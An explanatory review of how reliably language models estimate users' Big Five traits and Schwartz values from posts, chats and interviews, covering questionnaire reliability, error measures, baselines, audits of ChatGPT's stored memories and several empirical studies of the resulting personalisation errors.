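# How reliably language models estimate users' personality and values, and what the errors do to personalised answers

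## What is estimated and how it reaches a personalised answer

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, generates text piece by piece from the text it has received. When that text includes information about the person asking, the answer can differ from the generic answer, the one a complete stranger would get to the same question. Much of this personalisation relies on a model estimating, for example, how outgoing someone is or how much security matters to them, based on their posts, chats, purchases or demographic facts. The same model or another one then adapts an answer, a message or a recommendation to fit. Whether the result suits the person depends partly on how good the estimate was, and judging that requires a clear idea of what is being estimated.

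### Traits, values and attitudes

A trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness, while a state is a temporary condition, such as nerves before an exam. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, take this distinction from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. It creates a problem for anyone working from chat logs, because a single message often reflects a state.

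The Big Five are the five broad traits that personality researchers use most. Thørrisen and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, describe extraversion as being sociable and active, agreeableness as being soft-hearted and trusting, conscientiousness as being organised and reliable, and openness as being curious and creative. The fifth trait, neuroticism, is a tendency to be anxious and easily upset; many questionnaires score its opposite, emotional stability. The traits are dimensions rather than types, so everyone has a position on all five, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

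The ten-item inventory, or TIPI, is among the shortest ways to measure personality traits. The *Ten-Item Personality Inventory-(TIPI)* page lists ten pairs of adjectives after the words "I see myself as", and respondents rate each pair from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The pairs "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and "Reserved, quiet" measure extraversion. The second describes the opposite of extraversion, so the scorer subtracts its rating from 8 before averaging the two. If a hypothetical user, Ruth, rates the first pair 5 and the second 3, the second becomes 8 − 3 = 5, and her extraversion score is (5 + 5) / 2 = 5.0. Whether 5.0 is high depends on what other people score.

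Values are goals that people treat as important across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while opposite values conflict, as stimulation does with security. Most of the Schwartz questionnaires describe a person, for instance "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

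Averaging the items for one value gives a raw score, but researchers usually want to know a person's priorities, and some people answer "like me" to almost everything. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract each person's own average across the whole questionnaire. Suppose Ruth and her brother both average 5.0 on the security items, but Ruth averages 4.2 over all items and her brother 5.4. Their centred security scores are then +0.8 for Ruth and −0.4 for her brother. A model that labelled both of them "high on security" would be right about their raw scores but wrong about her brother's priorities. A system that estimates only security, without the other nine values, can't make this correction because it has no personal average to subtract.

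Beliefs and attitudes are narrower than traits and values. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and an attitude is a judgement for or against something in particular. In a typical survey item, respondents rate how strongly they agree that the government should reduce differences in income. The score is often that single answer or an average over a few related items. Researchers have no agreed list of attitudes as they do for traits. Two people who both rank universalism first among their values can still disagree about a particular tax.

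### Self-report as the reference

Nobody can observe Ruth's true extraversion directly, so researchers usually check a trait estimate against a reference score, most often the user's own questionnaire result. This is a reasonable choice because Ruth has seen herself in far more situations than any chat log covers, and because the fixed items and scoring rule let different research groups compare results. For the portrait items, Schwartz adds that people can recognise their own values in a described person even if they have never put those values into abstract words.

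The reference scores also contain error, and questionnaire length accounts for much of it. Thørrisen and Sadeghi list completion times for the main Big Five questionnaires of about 45 minutes for 240 items, 15 for 60 items, 5 for 44 items, and roughly one for the ten-item TIPI. The TIPI has only two items per trait, so there is little to average out a careless or idiosyncratic answer. In their review, TIPI scores correlated on average .68 with the 44-item inventory and .54 with the 240-item one. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) Squaring .68 gives .46, so the TIPI and the 44-item inventory share slightly less than half of their variation, even though both are designed to measure the same five traits. The original English TIPI has a higher correlation with the 44-item inventory, at .76.

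Thørrisen and Sadeghi also report low internal consistency, meaning agreement between the items of one scale. It averages .53, below the .70 researchers conventionally want, and is only .37 for agreeableness. Part of this is deliberate, since the TIPI's developers chose dissimilar items to cover more of each trait. Shorter value questionnaires also have lower internal consistency. By Schwartz's figures, the 21-item version averages .57 over the ten values and a newer 57-item version averages .77.

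People also answer differently when they retake a questionnaire. TIPI retest correlations average .74 across tested versions. *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students, reports retest figures between .53 and .69, depending on the trait, for another ten-item Big Five form. Some of the difference between sittings is noise and some may be real change, and two sittings alone cannot separate them.

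Answers can also be distorted by social desirability, the tendency to answer in ways that make a good impression. *The Role of Personal Values and Student Achievement in Academic Dishonesty* uses centring partly to reduce it. But centring removes only bias that raises all of a person's answers equally, so it doesn't correct for a respondent who exaggerates conscientiousness and is candid about the rest. The same person may also have polished the posts or career profile that the model reads, so the estimate and the reference can agree because they share a flattering bias.

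### One user, from profile to answer

A system produces a personalised answer for Ruth in four steps. It takes the profile it holds about her, estimates her traits from it, passes that estimate in some form to the answering model, and generates the answer she reads.

Ruth is 39 and keeps the books for a building firm. She has used an assistant for a year, mostly for spreadsheets and tax deadlines. In December she wrote that she could not face the office party and wanted a polite excuse. In spring she asked how to divide her savings between a fixed-rate account and shares. Her **profile** consists of these chats, her age and her town. It introduces error before a model estimates anything, because Ruth writes to the assistant about work but not about her Saturday dance class, and some of the text concerns other people, such as the speech she drafted for her brother.

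In the second step, a model reads the profile and returns a **trait estimate**, such as 2.5 for extraversion on the TIPI's seven-point scale. Ruth's own answers gave 5.0. The model has treated one skipped party as a habit, and perhaps added a stereotype about bookkeepers. A second run might return 3.5, because models commonly sample each next word from a probability distribution, as Ye and colleagues explain. Real systems fill gaps in similar ways. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) used a model to write profiles and behavioural traits from Wikipedia user pages. One of its researchers checked 50 users by hand and found the profiles largely faithful, with errors mostly in isolated facts. But where a page did not state the user's gender, the model typically inferred it from grammatical endings or a first name.

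The third step turns the estimate into **something the answering model can use**. Often that is a line of text in the prompt, the input that the model receives along with Ruth's question, such as "User is introverted and careful with money." This label replaces the number and leaves out how uncertain the estimate was, as well as the date and occasion of the remark behind it. In other systems the estimate stays a number. A hotel site might feed an extraversion score of 2.5 to a trained ranking model as one feature beside price and past bookings. How much an error in the score affects the ranking then depends on the weight that the model learned for extraversion. If engineers trained the model on questionnaire scores and later supply noisier estimates, that weight will tend to be too large.

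Finally, Ruth asks how she might celebrate her fortieth birthday. A generic answer would list a party, a dinner and a weekend away. The **personalised answer** suggests a quiet meal for four on a modest budget, but Ruth wanted a party with a dance floor. The answering model can also go wrong by ignoring the line about her, applying it to a question where it isn't relevant, or adding details it doesn't support. Even a correct estimate doesn't guarantee a good answer, since many introverts throw birthday parties. If Ruth had asked about a tax deadline instead, the wrong estimate would probably have done her no harm.

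*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, contains real pairs of answers with the same structure. When asked about a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory produces a general sightseeing plan. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife photography, strong air-conditioning and quiet dinners, all of which the user had mentioned before. *Dreaming* also shows a failure in which a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore later wants takeaway at home. The assistant relies on a remembered fact that was once correct but is now out of date, and lists places in Singapore that are open at five in the morning.

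### Prompted, fine-tuned and silent estimates

Engineers can build the estimator in the second step by prompting or fine-tuning a model. A prompted estimator is a general-purpose model with instructions, and perhaps some worked examples, in its input, and its parameters don't change. A fine-tuned estimator is a model that engineers have trained further on pairs of profiles and reference scores, which changes its parameters. Prompting needs little or no data, but the estimates can shift with the wording of the instructions. Fine-tuning can teach the model how scores spread in a population, but it risks poor estimates for people unlike those in the training set.

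*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a related task, predicting the notes that ChatGPT stores about its users. Three open models were either prompted with ten worked examples or fine-tuned on about 87, all from the same five users. The predictions were scored on how similar they were in meaning to the real notes. Prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same for Qwen2.5 (.68 and .70) and Gemma 3 (.62 and .59), but fine-tuning was much better for the smaller GPT-OSS (.49 and .65). With so few training users, this is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, but it suggests that a capable model needs very little instruction to write plausible notes about someone.

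For anyone checking a system, the bigger difference is between estimates that exist as a score or a sentence and inferences that are never stated separately. If an engineer puts Ruth's old chats into the prompt with her birthday question, the answer may lean towards quiet dinners without any line stating that she is introverted, so there is no 2.5 to compare with her 5.0. The inference may become visible only by accident. *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026), a doctor's account, describes a routine question to an assistant about a child's rash. The assistant answered, then added, "Are you asking about one of your patients, or one of your grandchildren?"

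### Two audits of ChatGPT's memory

Stored notes are easier to study than unrecorded inferences, and two research groups have examined them at scale. Both used ChatGPT data that volunteers had exported and donated.

Dash and colleagues (ACM Web Conference 2026) audited the ChatGPT memories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of them. To see who had initiated each entry, they searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a September 2026 audit of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, Zaman and Hoque found that 4.64% of 7,051 entries, from 766 users, followed a request. They added Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu trigger phrases and allowed for misspellings.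 Both teams matched keywords and would miss requests phrased in other ways, which partly explains why their results agree. Still, they would have to have missed a very large number of requests for most entries to have come from users asking.

In the first audit, 52% of entries contained psychological information. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o sort entries into seven kinds of mental state, and its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time on a sample. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, intentions in 16%, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%. "Desires" includes preferences and goals, so a musical taste counts. These categories are closer to the third step of Ruth's chain, sentences about a person ready to go into a prompt, than to Big Five scores. Zaman and Hoque looked at health information and don't report a comparable figure for psychological information.

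Passing remarks become lasting descriptions mostly because the stored entry omits the context in which they were made. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and the stored entry was "User likes Nirvana." Another entry, "User did not know what a Gantt chart was", also records that the user then learned it, so it permanently stores a lack of knowledge that the user no longer had. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Dash and colleagues rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups would be about 185 of the 2,050 entries, although some of the low ratings arose because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded.

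Those ratings are better evidence than the paper's headline claim that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The 84% is the average share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, and it falls to 47% when each entry is compared only with the message that triggered it. Neither measure accounts for time, although an entry that paraphrases a message faithfully can still mislead a month later.

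Zaman and Hoque make this point most strongly. They report that ChatGPT stored temporary questions about symptoms as ongoing conditions, with entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" (they replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones). This pattern is plausible, and it is serious for a health assistant. But they give examples without counting how often it happens, and they leave out the messages behind those entries, so a reader cannot tell whether "persistent" was the user's own word. Of the 7,051 entries, 125 were about symptoms. Their broader health figure is also doubtful, because the classifier marked 41% of entries as health disclosures but gave 82% of all entries the score reserved for "no personal health data".

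Both audits describe the older saved-memory system. OpenAI has since moved to a background process that synthesises memory from many conversations and updates it over time, so "going to Singapore in July" can later become a past trip. Users can view and correct a summary. The change may well reduce errors from outdated memories, but it also makes the system harder for outsiders to check. Zaman and Hoque note that individual entries are no longer visible by default and, as far as they know, no longer appear in the data export.

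*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a November audit of five commercial assistants, compared what each product displays as memory with what probing could reveal. Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes under the basic test conditions. ChatGPT displayed 39.8% of the attributes tested, Replika 38.6% and Claude 25.3%. On average across the products, the most fine-grained probes revealed 21.2% more stored memory than the users' memory pages did.

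## How to measure the error of a trait estimate

Ruth's extraversion score was 5.0 based on her own answers, but the model estimated it at 2.5. Even a good estimator could make one error that large, so researchers compare estimates with reference scores across many people. They can check the errors in several ways, and an estimator that easily passes one check can fail another.

### Repeatability and agreement between models

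The easiest check is to run the model again on the same profiles. Researchers usually express repeatability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had GPT-4o Mini score 50 interview transcripts three times, shuffling the text each time. The ICC for conscientiousness was a perfect 1.00. But when three other models scored the full set of 518 people, the best correlation with self-reported conscientiousness was only .25. Ideally both figures would come from the same model, but even then a high ICC wouldn't show that the scores were accurate, because a program that scored conscientiousness by counting the letters in people's surnames would also give the same scores every time.

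The lowest ICC that Zhu and colleagues report is .81, for agreeableness. That figure is for the average of all three runs, and the equivalent for a single run is about .59. A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words. Setting it to zero removes the variation between runs but leaves any mistake the model makes every time.

Different models may share mistakes, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Big Five scores for a set of dialogues depended little on which of two models did the scoring. The researchers treat this only as consistency between model judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. A Google model and a Writer model agreed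 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from .74 to .82, compared with the usual .1 to .3 for human forecasters.

Neither of those studies involved personality, so the exact figures may not carry over. If they do, averaging several models would reduce error very little. With three equally accurate models and an error correlation of .77, the typical error of the average would be √(0.77 + 0.23/3) = 0.92 times that of one model, compared with 0.68 times if the correlation were .2.

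### What a correlation means for one person

Convergent validity is the correlation between estimates and reference scores, so it measures whether the people a model rates higher also rate themselves higher. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, two formulas can convert a correlation such as .3 into terms that are easier to picture.

If you make the best possible use of an estimate, the remaining uncertainty about someone's score is √(1 − r²) standard deviations. (The standard deviation, or SD, describes how far people typically are from the average; about two thirds of people are within one SD of it.) Without an estimate, the uncertainty is 1 SD. An estimate with r = 0.3 reduces it to √(1 − 0.09) = 0.95 SD, and one with r = 0.44 reduces it to √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90 SD. Suppose extraversion has an SD of 1.4 points on the seven-point TIPI scale. A range containing 95% of people's scores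 would extend 2.7 points either side of the best guess without an estimate, and 2.6 points with an estimate at r = 0.3.

The chance that an estimate places someone on the correct side of the average is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For r = 0.3, arcsin(r) is 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097, so the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For r = 0.44, the chance is about 65%.

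| Correlation | Remaining uncertainty | Right side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.99 SD | 53% |
| .30 | 0.95 SD | 60% |
| .44 | 0.90 SD | 65% |
| .68 | 0.73 SD | 74% |
| .90 | 0.44 SD | 86% |

The row for .68 uses the average correlation between the TIPI and the 44-item questionnaire, so even two questionnaires for the same traits would put about a quarter of people on different sides of the average. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a statistics teaching page, credits the formula to Dunlap and applies it to Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40. A man who is taller than average has a 63% chance of having a son who is too. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain that the same percentage is the chance that two people picked at random come in the same order on both measures. If a model whose estimates correlate with questionnaire scores at r = 0.3 rates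 Ruth as more outgoing than a colleague, their questionnaires will agree about six times in ten.

These percentages are averages over everyone, and they are higher for people whose scores are far from the average. At r = 0.3, the estimate for someone whose score is 2 SDs above the average has a 74% chance of also being above it. For someone 0.2 SDs above, the chance is 53%.

### Correcting for an unreliable reference

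Part of the gap between a model's estimate and the questionnaire score used as the reference comes from random error in the questionnaire. This error weakens the measured correlation, an effect called attenuation. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would have been without it. Correcting for error in the reference alone means dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability. For example, if the measured correlation is .30 and the reliability is .74, the average retest correlation of the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), the corrected correlation is .30/√.74 = .35.

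The full version of the formula also divides by the square root of the estimate's reliability. That is reasonable for a psychologist studying how two traits are related, but it's wrong for judging a product, which has to use the estimate with all its noise. For the same reason, a team that only wants to predict questionnaire answers should leave the correlation uncorrected.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the questionnaire and the profile share a flattering bias, that bias raises the correlation, and the correction raises it further by dividing it by a number below 1. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the correlation with shared error included, a case in which the simple formula no longer holds.

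A low or uncertain reliability is another reason not to correct the correlation. Correcting a correlation of .30 with the TIPI's average internal consistency of .53, instead of its retest reliability, would give .41, so the choice of coefficient matters more than many of the differences between models. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was .80 but the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the standard margin of error is too narrow because it treats the reliability as known exactly. In one of his examples, with reliabilities of .5 and each figure estimated from 100 people, the lower end of the 95% interval falls from .95 to .84 when the formula allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities.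 The correction makes little difference when the reference measure is reliable. *A standard for test reliability in group research* makes this point for reliabilities above .80, where a true correlation of .30 would still be observed as at least .27.

Correcting the correlation doesn't change Ruth's estimate, which is still 2.5. Anyone who reports a corrected correlation should also give the raw one, the reliability they used and its source.

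### Average error, bias and spread

The mean absolute error (MAE) is in scale points, so an MAE of 0.5 on a five-point scale means that estimates are half a point off on average. The MAE is easy to interpret, but a low value can be misleading because most people are close to the average. For a normally distributed trait, giving everyone the average score produces an MAE of about 0.80 SD. An estimator with r = 0.3 lowers this to 0.76 SD at best. On a five-point scale with an SD of 0.75, that is a drop from 0.60 to 0.57 points.

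Looser measures of accuracy are even easier to score well on. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often the model's band was the right one or next to it. Most results were above 70%, but a program that answered "moderate" for everybody would score 100%, since moderate is next to both of the other bands. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, never exceeded .09 for the five traits.

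A model's estimates can also be too high or too low on the whole, and too spread out or too bunched together. In the same study, the models placed nearly 300 more people in the high band for agreeableness and conscientiousness than the roughly 100 who belonged there. Correlation doesn't register this kind of bias at all, since adding a point to everyone's estimate leaves it unchanged. The average squared error does register it, and splits into three parts:

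(difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2(1 − r) × SD of estimates × SD of reference scores

Suppose the reference scores have an SD of 0.8, the estimates have the same mean and SD, and r = 0.3. The bias terms are zero and the squared error is 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.90. Giving everyone the average reference score would produce an error of 0.8² = 0.64. Estimates can therefore contain real information about people and still have a larger error than the average would. When the estimates vary as much as the reference scores, they need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the average. If the estimates in this example were also half a point too high on average, the error would rise to 1.15. Correcting their mean and shrinking them towards it until their SD is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 would reduce the error to 0.58.

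Matching averages show very little about the accuracy of individual estimates. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compares chat-based scores with questionnaire scores and interprets non-significant differences in their means as "strong consistency" for three traits, but swapping two people's chat-based scores would leave the mean unchanged.

Errors should also be reported separately for people near the average and people far from it. Estimating that everyone is average gives an MAE of 0.32 SD for the middle half of a normal distribution and 1.27 SD for the lowest and highest quarters. People in those outer quarters have the most to gain from personalisation, but an overall MAE can hide how badly personalisation serves them.

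### Baselines

An MAE of 0.7 can only be interpreted against a baseline, and the choice of baseline often decides whether a method appears to work. Random scores between 1 and 5 are very easy to beat. Always answering with the midpoint is harder to beat, and the population-mean baseline, which gives everyone the published average, is usually harder still. The hardest of these constant answers to beat is the average of the people in the test, though a new system wouldn't know it without collecting some questionnaires. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an MAE of 0.762 for 46 shoppers, which is better than published norms (0.836) but worse than the sample's own mean (0.662). R-squared, another common measure, has the comparison with the mean built in. *FACET* (2026) reports values from .008 for neuroticism to .328 for openness,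 so its neuroticism estimates were almost no better than a constant.

A baseline that draws a random score from the population's distribution is much easier to beat than one that always guesses the population average. Both the draws and the users' scores vary, so if scores are normally distributed, the random baseline's mean absolute error is about 1.4 times as large.

Evaluating a language model requires one more baseline, the same model without the user's profile. A model's default predictions of how people answer questionnaires can score fairly well even when it has no information about the user.

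### A test on 125 Facebook users

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues ran most of these comparisons in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took personality questionnaires and shared their posts. They kept the 125 users in the still-public part of the data who had at least 25 posts. These users had written an average of 867 words each. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) read each user's posts and answered the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, as that user. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the users' own scores. They asked for all 60 answers at once in some runs and one at a time in others, and repeated everything without the posts.

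Their main baseline was a random draw from the scores of a large internet sample, with that sample's mean and the scale midpoint as secondary references. The table gives some of the results they highlight. The last column is 0.80 times the SD of these 125 users' scores, which estimates the error from always guessing their average.

| Model, trait and format | MAE with posts | MAE without posts | Random draw | Always the average (estimate) |
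|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, openness, one item at a time | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, openness, one item at a time | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness, one item at a time | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, neuroticism, all at once | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Llama, agreeableness, all at once | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Every model in the table beat the random draw when it had the posts, but none beat the average. Gemma did slightly better without the posts. They helped Llama a great deal, but mainly because its default answers were so poor. Di Cursi and colleagues similarly conclude that a low average error doesn't show that a model is using information about the person. The estimated column suggests that their results are weaker than they look against the main baseline.

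An average error can hide large differences between users. GPT-4's MAE for openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. This was an unusually open group, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, and predicting about 4.6 for everyone would produce roughly the same three errors. GPT-4 could therefore have produced this pattern by rating nearly everyone as very open, without telling users apart. A correlation would help show whether it could distinguish between them, but the researchers chose not to report any, partly because the predictions varied so little. A few other results were more encouraging. For agreeableness, GPT-4 with the users' posts compared well with GPT-4 without them, especially among the least agreeable users.

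In a follow-up test, each model received the user's true Big Five scores instead of the posts and had to answer the questionnaire in line with them. For extraversion and neuroticism, GPT-4's error stayed below the baselines in all three parts of the distribution. On the other traits its advantage was less clear, and the small models remained close to the baselines for at least one of the outer quarters. So some of the error in the main test probably arose when the model turned its estimate of the user's personality into 60 answers. The same kind of error could occur in any product that stores a correct trait score and relies on a model to apply it.

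Adding more of a user's posts didn't reliably help either, as errors fell for some users and traits and rose for others. Repeated runs at temperature zero were nearly identical at every length, so these errors were repeatable too.

These error figures may well be out of date, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable. Some of the disagreement must also come from comparing two questionnaires, because the app collected its reference scores before the BFI-2 existed. Neither problem affects the comparison between answers with and without the posts, which any team can repeat with a newer model.

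### Stable differences and passing states

All of these checks treat a questionnaire score as the target, but the text a model reads mixes lasting traits with passing states. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas: State Beats Trait* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, January 2026) tried to measure how much of the variation in such text is stable.

The researchers took 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three from each person and each in a different community. Two tools extracted features from every post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other with GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used each set of features to answer questionnaires as the post's author, which produced scores on 26 scales covering the Big Five, Schwartz's values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variation in these scores. The other 72–74% was between posts by the same person,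 which the researchers attribute mainly to the person's state when writing. Some patterns make sense, such as higher neuroticism in a forum about suicide and higher security in one about personal finance. But these scores may partly reflect the topic, since a post about pensions will mention security whoever writes it.

The split is much less certain than the headline suggests, because the 72–74% includes measurement error and no user filled in a questionnaire that could show how large that error is. The two methods' scores for the same scale correlated at only .06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to different calibration, but a correlation ignores differences in level and spread, so the methods disagreed about which posts were high on a trait. The researchers point instead to a correlation of .71 between the two 26-scale profiles of the same post, but that figure can be high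 just because almost everyone scores low on gambling and high on benevolence.

Even the 26–28% may be mostly noise. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the between-person figure is inflated, because an average of three posts still contains sampling error. If the scores were pure noise, the averages would have a third of the variance of single posts, and this method would attribute (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 25% of the variation to differences between people. If the inflation works this way, noise would give a figure just above 25% on all 26 scales, although the researchers argue that it would not give such similar results.

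A person's behaviour on one occasion is limited evidence of their lasting traits. In William Fleeson's studies of how people express the Big Five from one occasion to the next, stable differences between people typically account for 20–40% of the variance. If the share is 30%, even a perfect measurement of one occasion could correlate at most √.30 ≈ .55 with the person's lasting trait. Averaging ten independent occasions would raise that maximum to about .90.

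Harry and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a user's state. They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both without a profile and with each of six profiles, such as an anxious person or an ambitious one. The answers differed from the no-profile answer by about the same amount for every profile, and the researchers conclude that the models are "state-blind". But answers can differ from the no-profile answer by the same amount in different ways, and the answers for different profiles did differ from each other. The prompt also told the model to respond as the person described, so the experiment tested role-play rather than how a model would advise an anxious user.

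In the researchers' last experiment, three reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, rated identical answers with and without a profile of the user attached. With the anxious profile, one reward model raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations and the other two lowered theirs by about 1.1. Each reward model moved its scores in the same direction for all six profiles, so most of the effect seems to come from having any profile in the prompt. The researchers instead present the result for the anxious profile as contradictory treatment of vulnerable users.

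## Estimating personality from posts, interviews and chats

Much of the early evidence on language models as personality judges comes from Facebook posts, because the myPersonality app had already collected posts and questionnaires from the same people. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) took a random sample of 1,000 adult users of the app, all of whom had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each person's latest 200 updates (about 3,400 words) in batches of 20, scoring each trait from 1 to 5 without worked examples. The researchers then averaged the ratings over batches and over three runs.

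The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at .29 on average, which would put about 60% of people on the correct side of the mean. GPT-4's correlations were .33 for openness, .32 for extraversion and agreeableness, .29 for neuroticism and .26 for conscientiousness. GPT-3.5's were .02 to .05 lower on each trait, but no difference was statistically significant. Correlations between GPT-4's ratings from separate runs ranged from .73 to .94. Its ratings were least repeatable for openness, even though they agreed best with self-reports on that trait.

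These figures drew attention because nobody had trained the models for the task. Peters and Matz compare them with an older model trained on Facebook posts and questionnaire scores, whose correlations averaged .37. More text helped at first, but most correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates.

Both models were also consistently biased, rating people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves. On the questionnaires, the biggest gender difference was that women scored higher on neuroticism. The models' ratings did not show that difference, but were higher for women on the other four traits. The ratings still correlated with self-reports about as strongly for men as for women.

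### Two years of posts from Italian users

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used newer posts and models but a much shorter questionnaire. In spring 2018, 1,214 Italian Facebook users completed the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). About three quarters were women, and about three quarters were aged 18 to 25. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each rated every user from 1 to 7, ten times for each of the two years before the questionnaire. The average user had 35 entries in the later year and 59 in the earlier one.

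Gemini's estimates were very repeatable, with a single-run intraclass correlation of about .90 or higher for every trait. GPT-4o's single-run correlations ranged from .64 for conscientiousness to .89 for agreeableness, and averaging its ten runs raised them to about .95 or higher for every trait. The table shows how well these averaged estimates agreed with each other and with the users' own answers.

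| Trait | One year with the next | GPT-4o with Gemini | With self-report | With self-report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .57 | .83 | .23 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .51 | .76 | .14 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .44 | .64 | .17 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | .58 | .13 | .18 |
| Openness | .60 | .79 | .20 | .31 |

The two models agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the users. Marengo and colleagues take this as a sign that both pick up the same signals of personality. But the models could also share a stereotype, for example that people who post party photos are outgoing. The agreement between years is more informative, because it comes from two separate sets of posts. It shows that the estimates reflect something lasting about how a person posts, though that may not be a good guide to how outgoing they are.

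The abstract gives only the corrected correlations, .18 to .31, without labelling them as corrected. They match a correction based on the questionnaire's internal consistency. That correction is generous because internal consistency was low in this sample, at .32 for agreeableness and .42 for openness. Using the average retest correlation of .74 from Thørrisen and Sadeghi's review of the TIPI instead would raise the correlation for openness from .20 to .23, rather than .31.

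The raw correlations average .17, compared with about .30 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The gap is partly due to measuring each trait with two items, and these users had also written fewer posts. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for sex and age, which removes any accuracy a model gains just by recognising that a user is, say, a young woman.

Both models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness, as in the earlier study, and overestimated extraversion. Their average estimates for neuroticism and openness were close to the users' own. These comparisons don't show whether the models score people too low or people score themselves too high, but a product that compares the estimates with questionnaire norms would get users' trait levels wrong either way.

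The paper compares the models' average error only with that of random guesses between 1 and 7, but its figures also allow a comparison with always answering 4, the midpoint, which is harder to beat. The squared error of random guessing equals that of always answering 4 plus the variance of the guesses, which is 3 if they can be any number from 1 to 7 and 4 if they are whole numbers. Subtracting 3 from the published baselines gives a squared error for the midpoint of at most 2.6 for extraversion, 3.3 for conscientiousness and 2.1 for neuroticism. The best model results were 3.1, 5.2 and 2.2, so always answering 4 would have had a smaller squared error than the language models on these three of the five traits. For the other two, it depends on which kind of random guess the researchers used.

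### Interviews and diaries

Interviews produce longer and more connected text than status updates, but they haven't reliably led to better estimates. Zhu and colleagues, whose repeatability results are in the previous section, used 555 interviews from five American studies of how people cope with stress. The participants were firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. They spoke for up to three minutes on each of three to five open questions, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words. The reference scores came from the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire that 518 participants had completed.

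The highest correlation in that study, .27, was for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was GPT-4.1 mini's .25 for conscientiousness. In the main comparison, no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. Using only the first 100 words of a transcript produced correlations below .06 for most traits. The first 1,000 words worked better than the full transcript.

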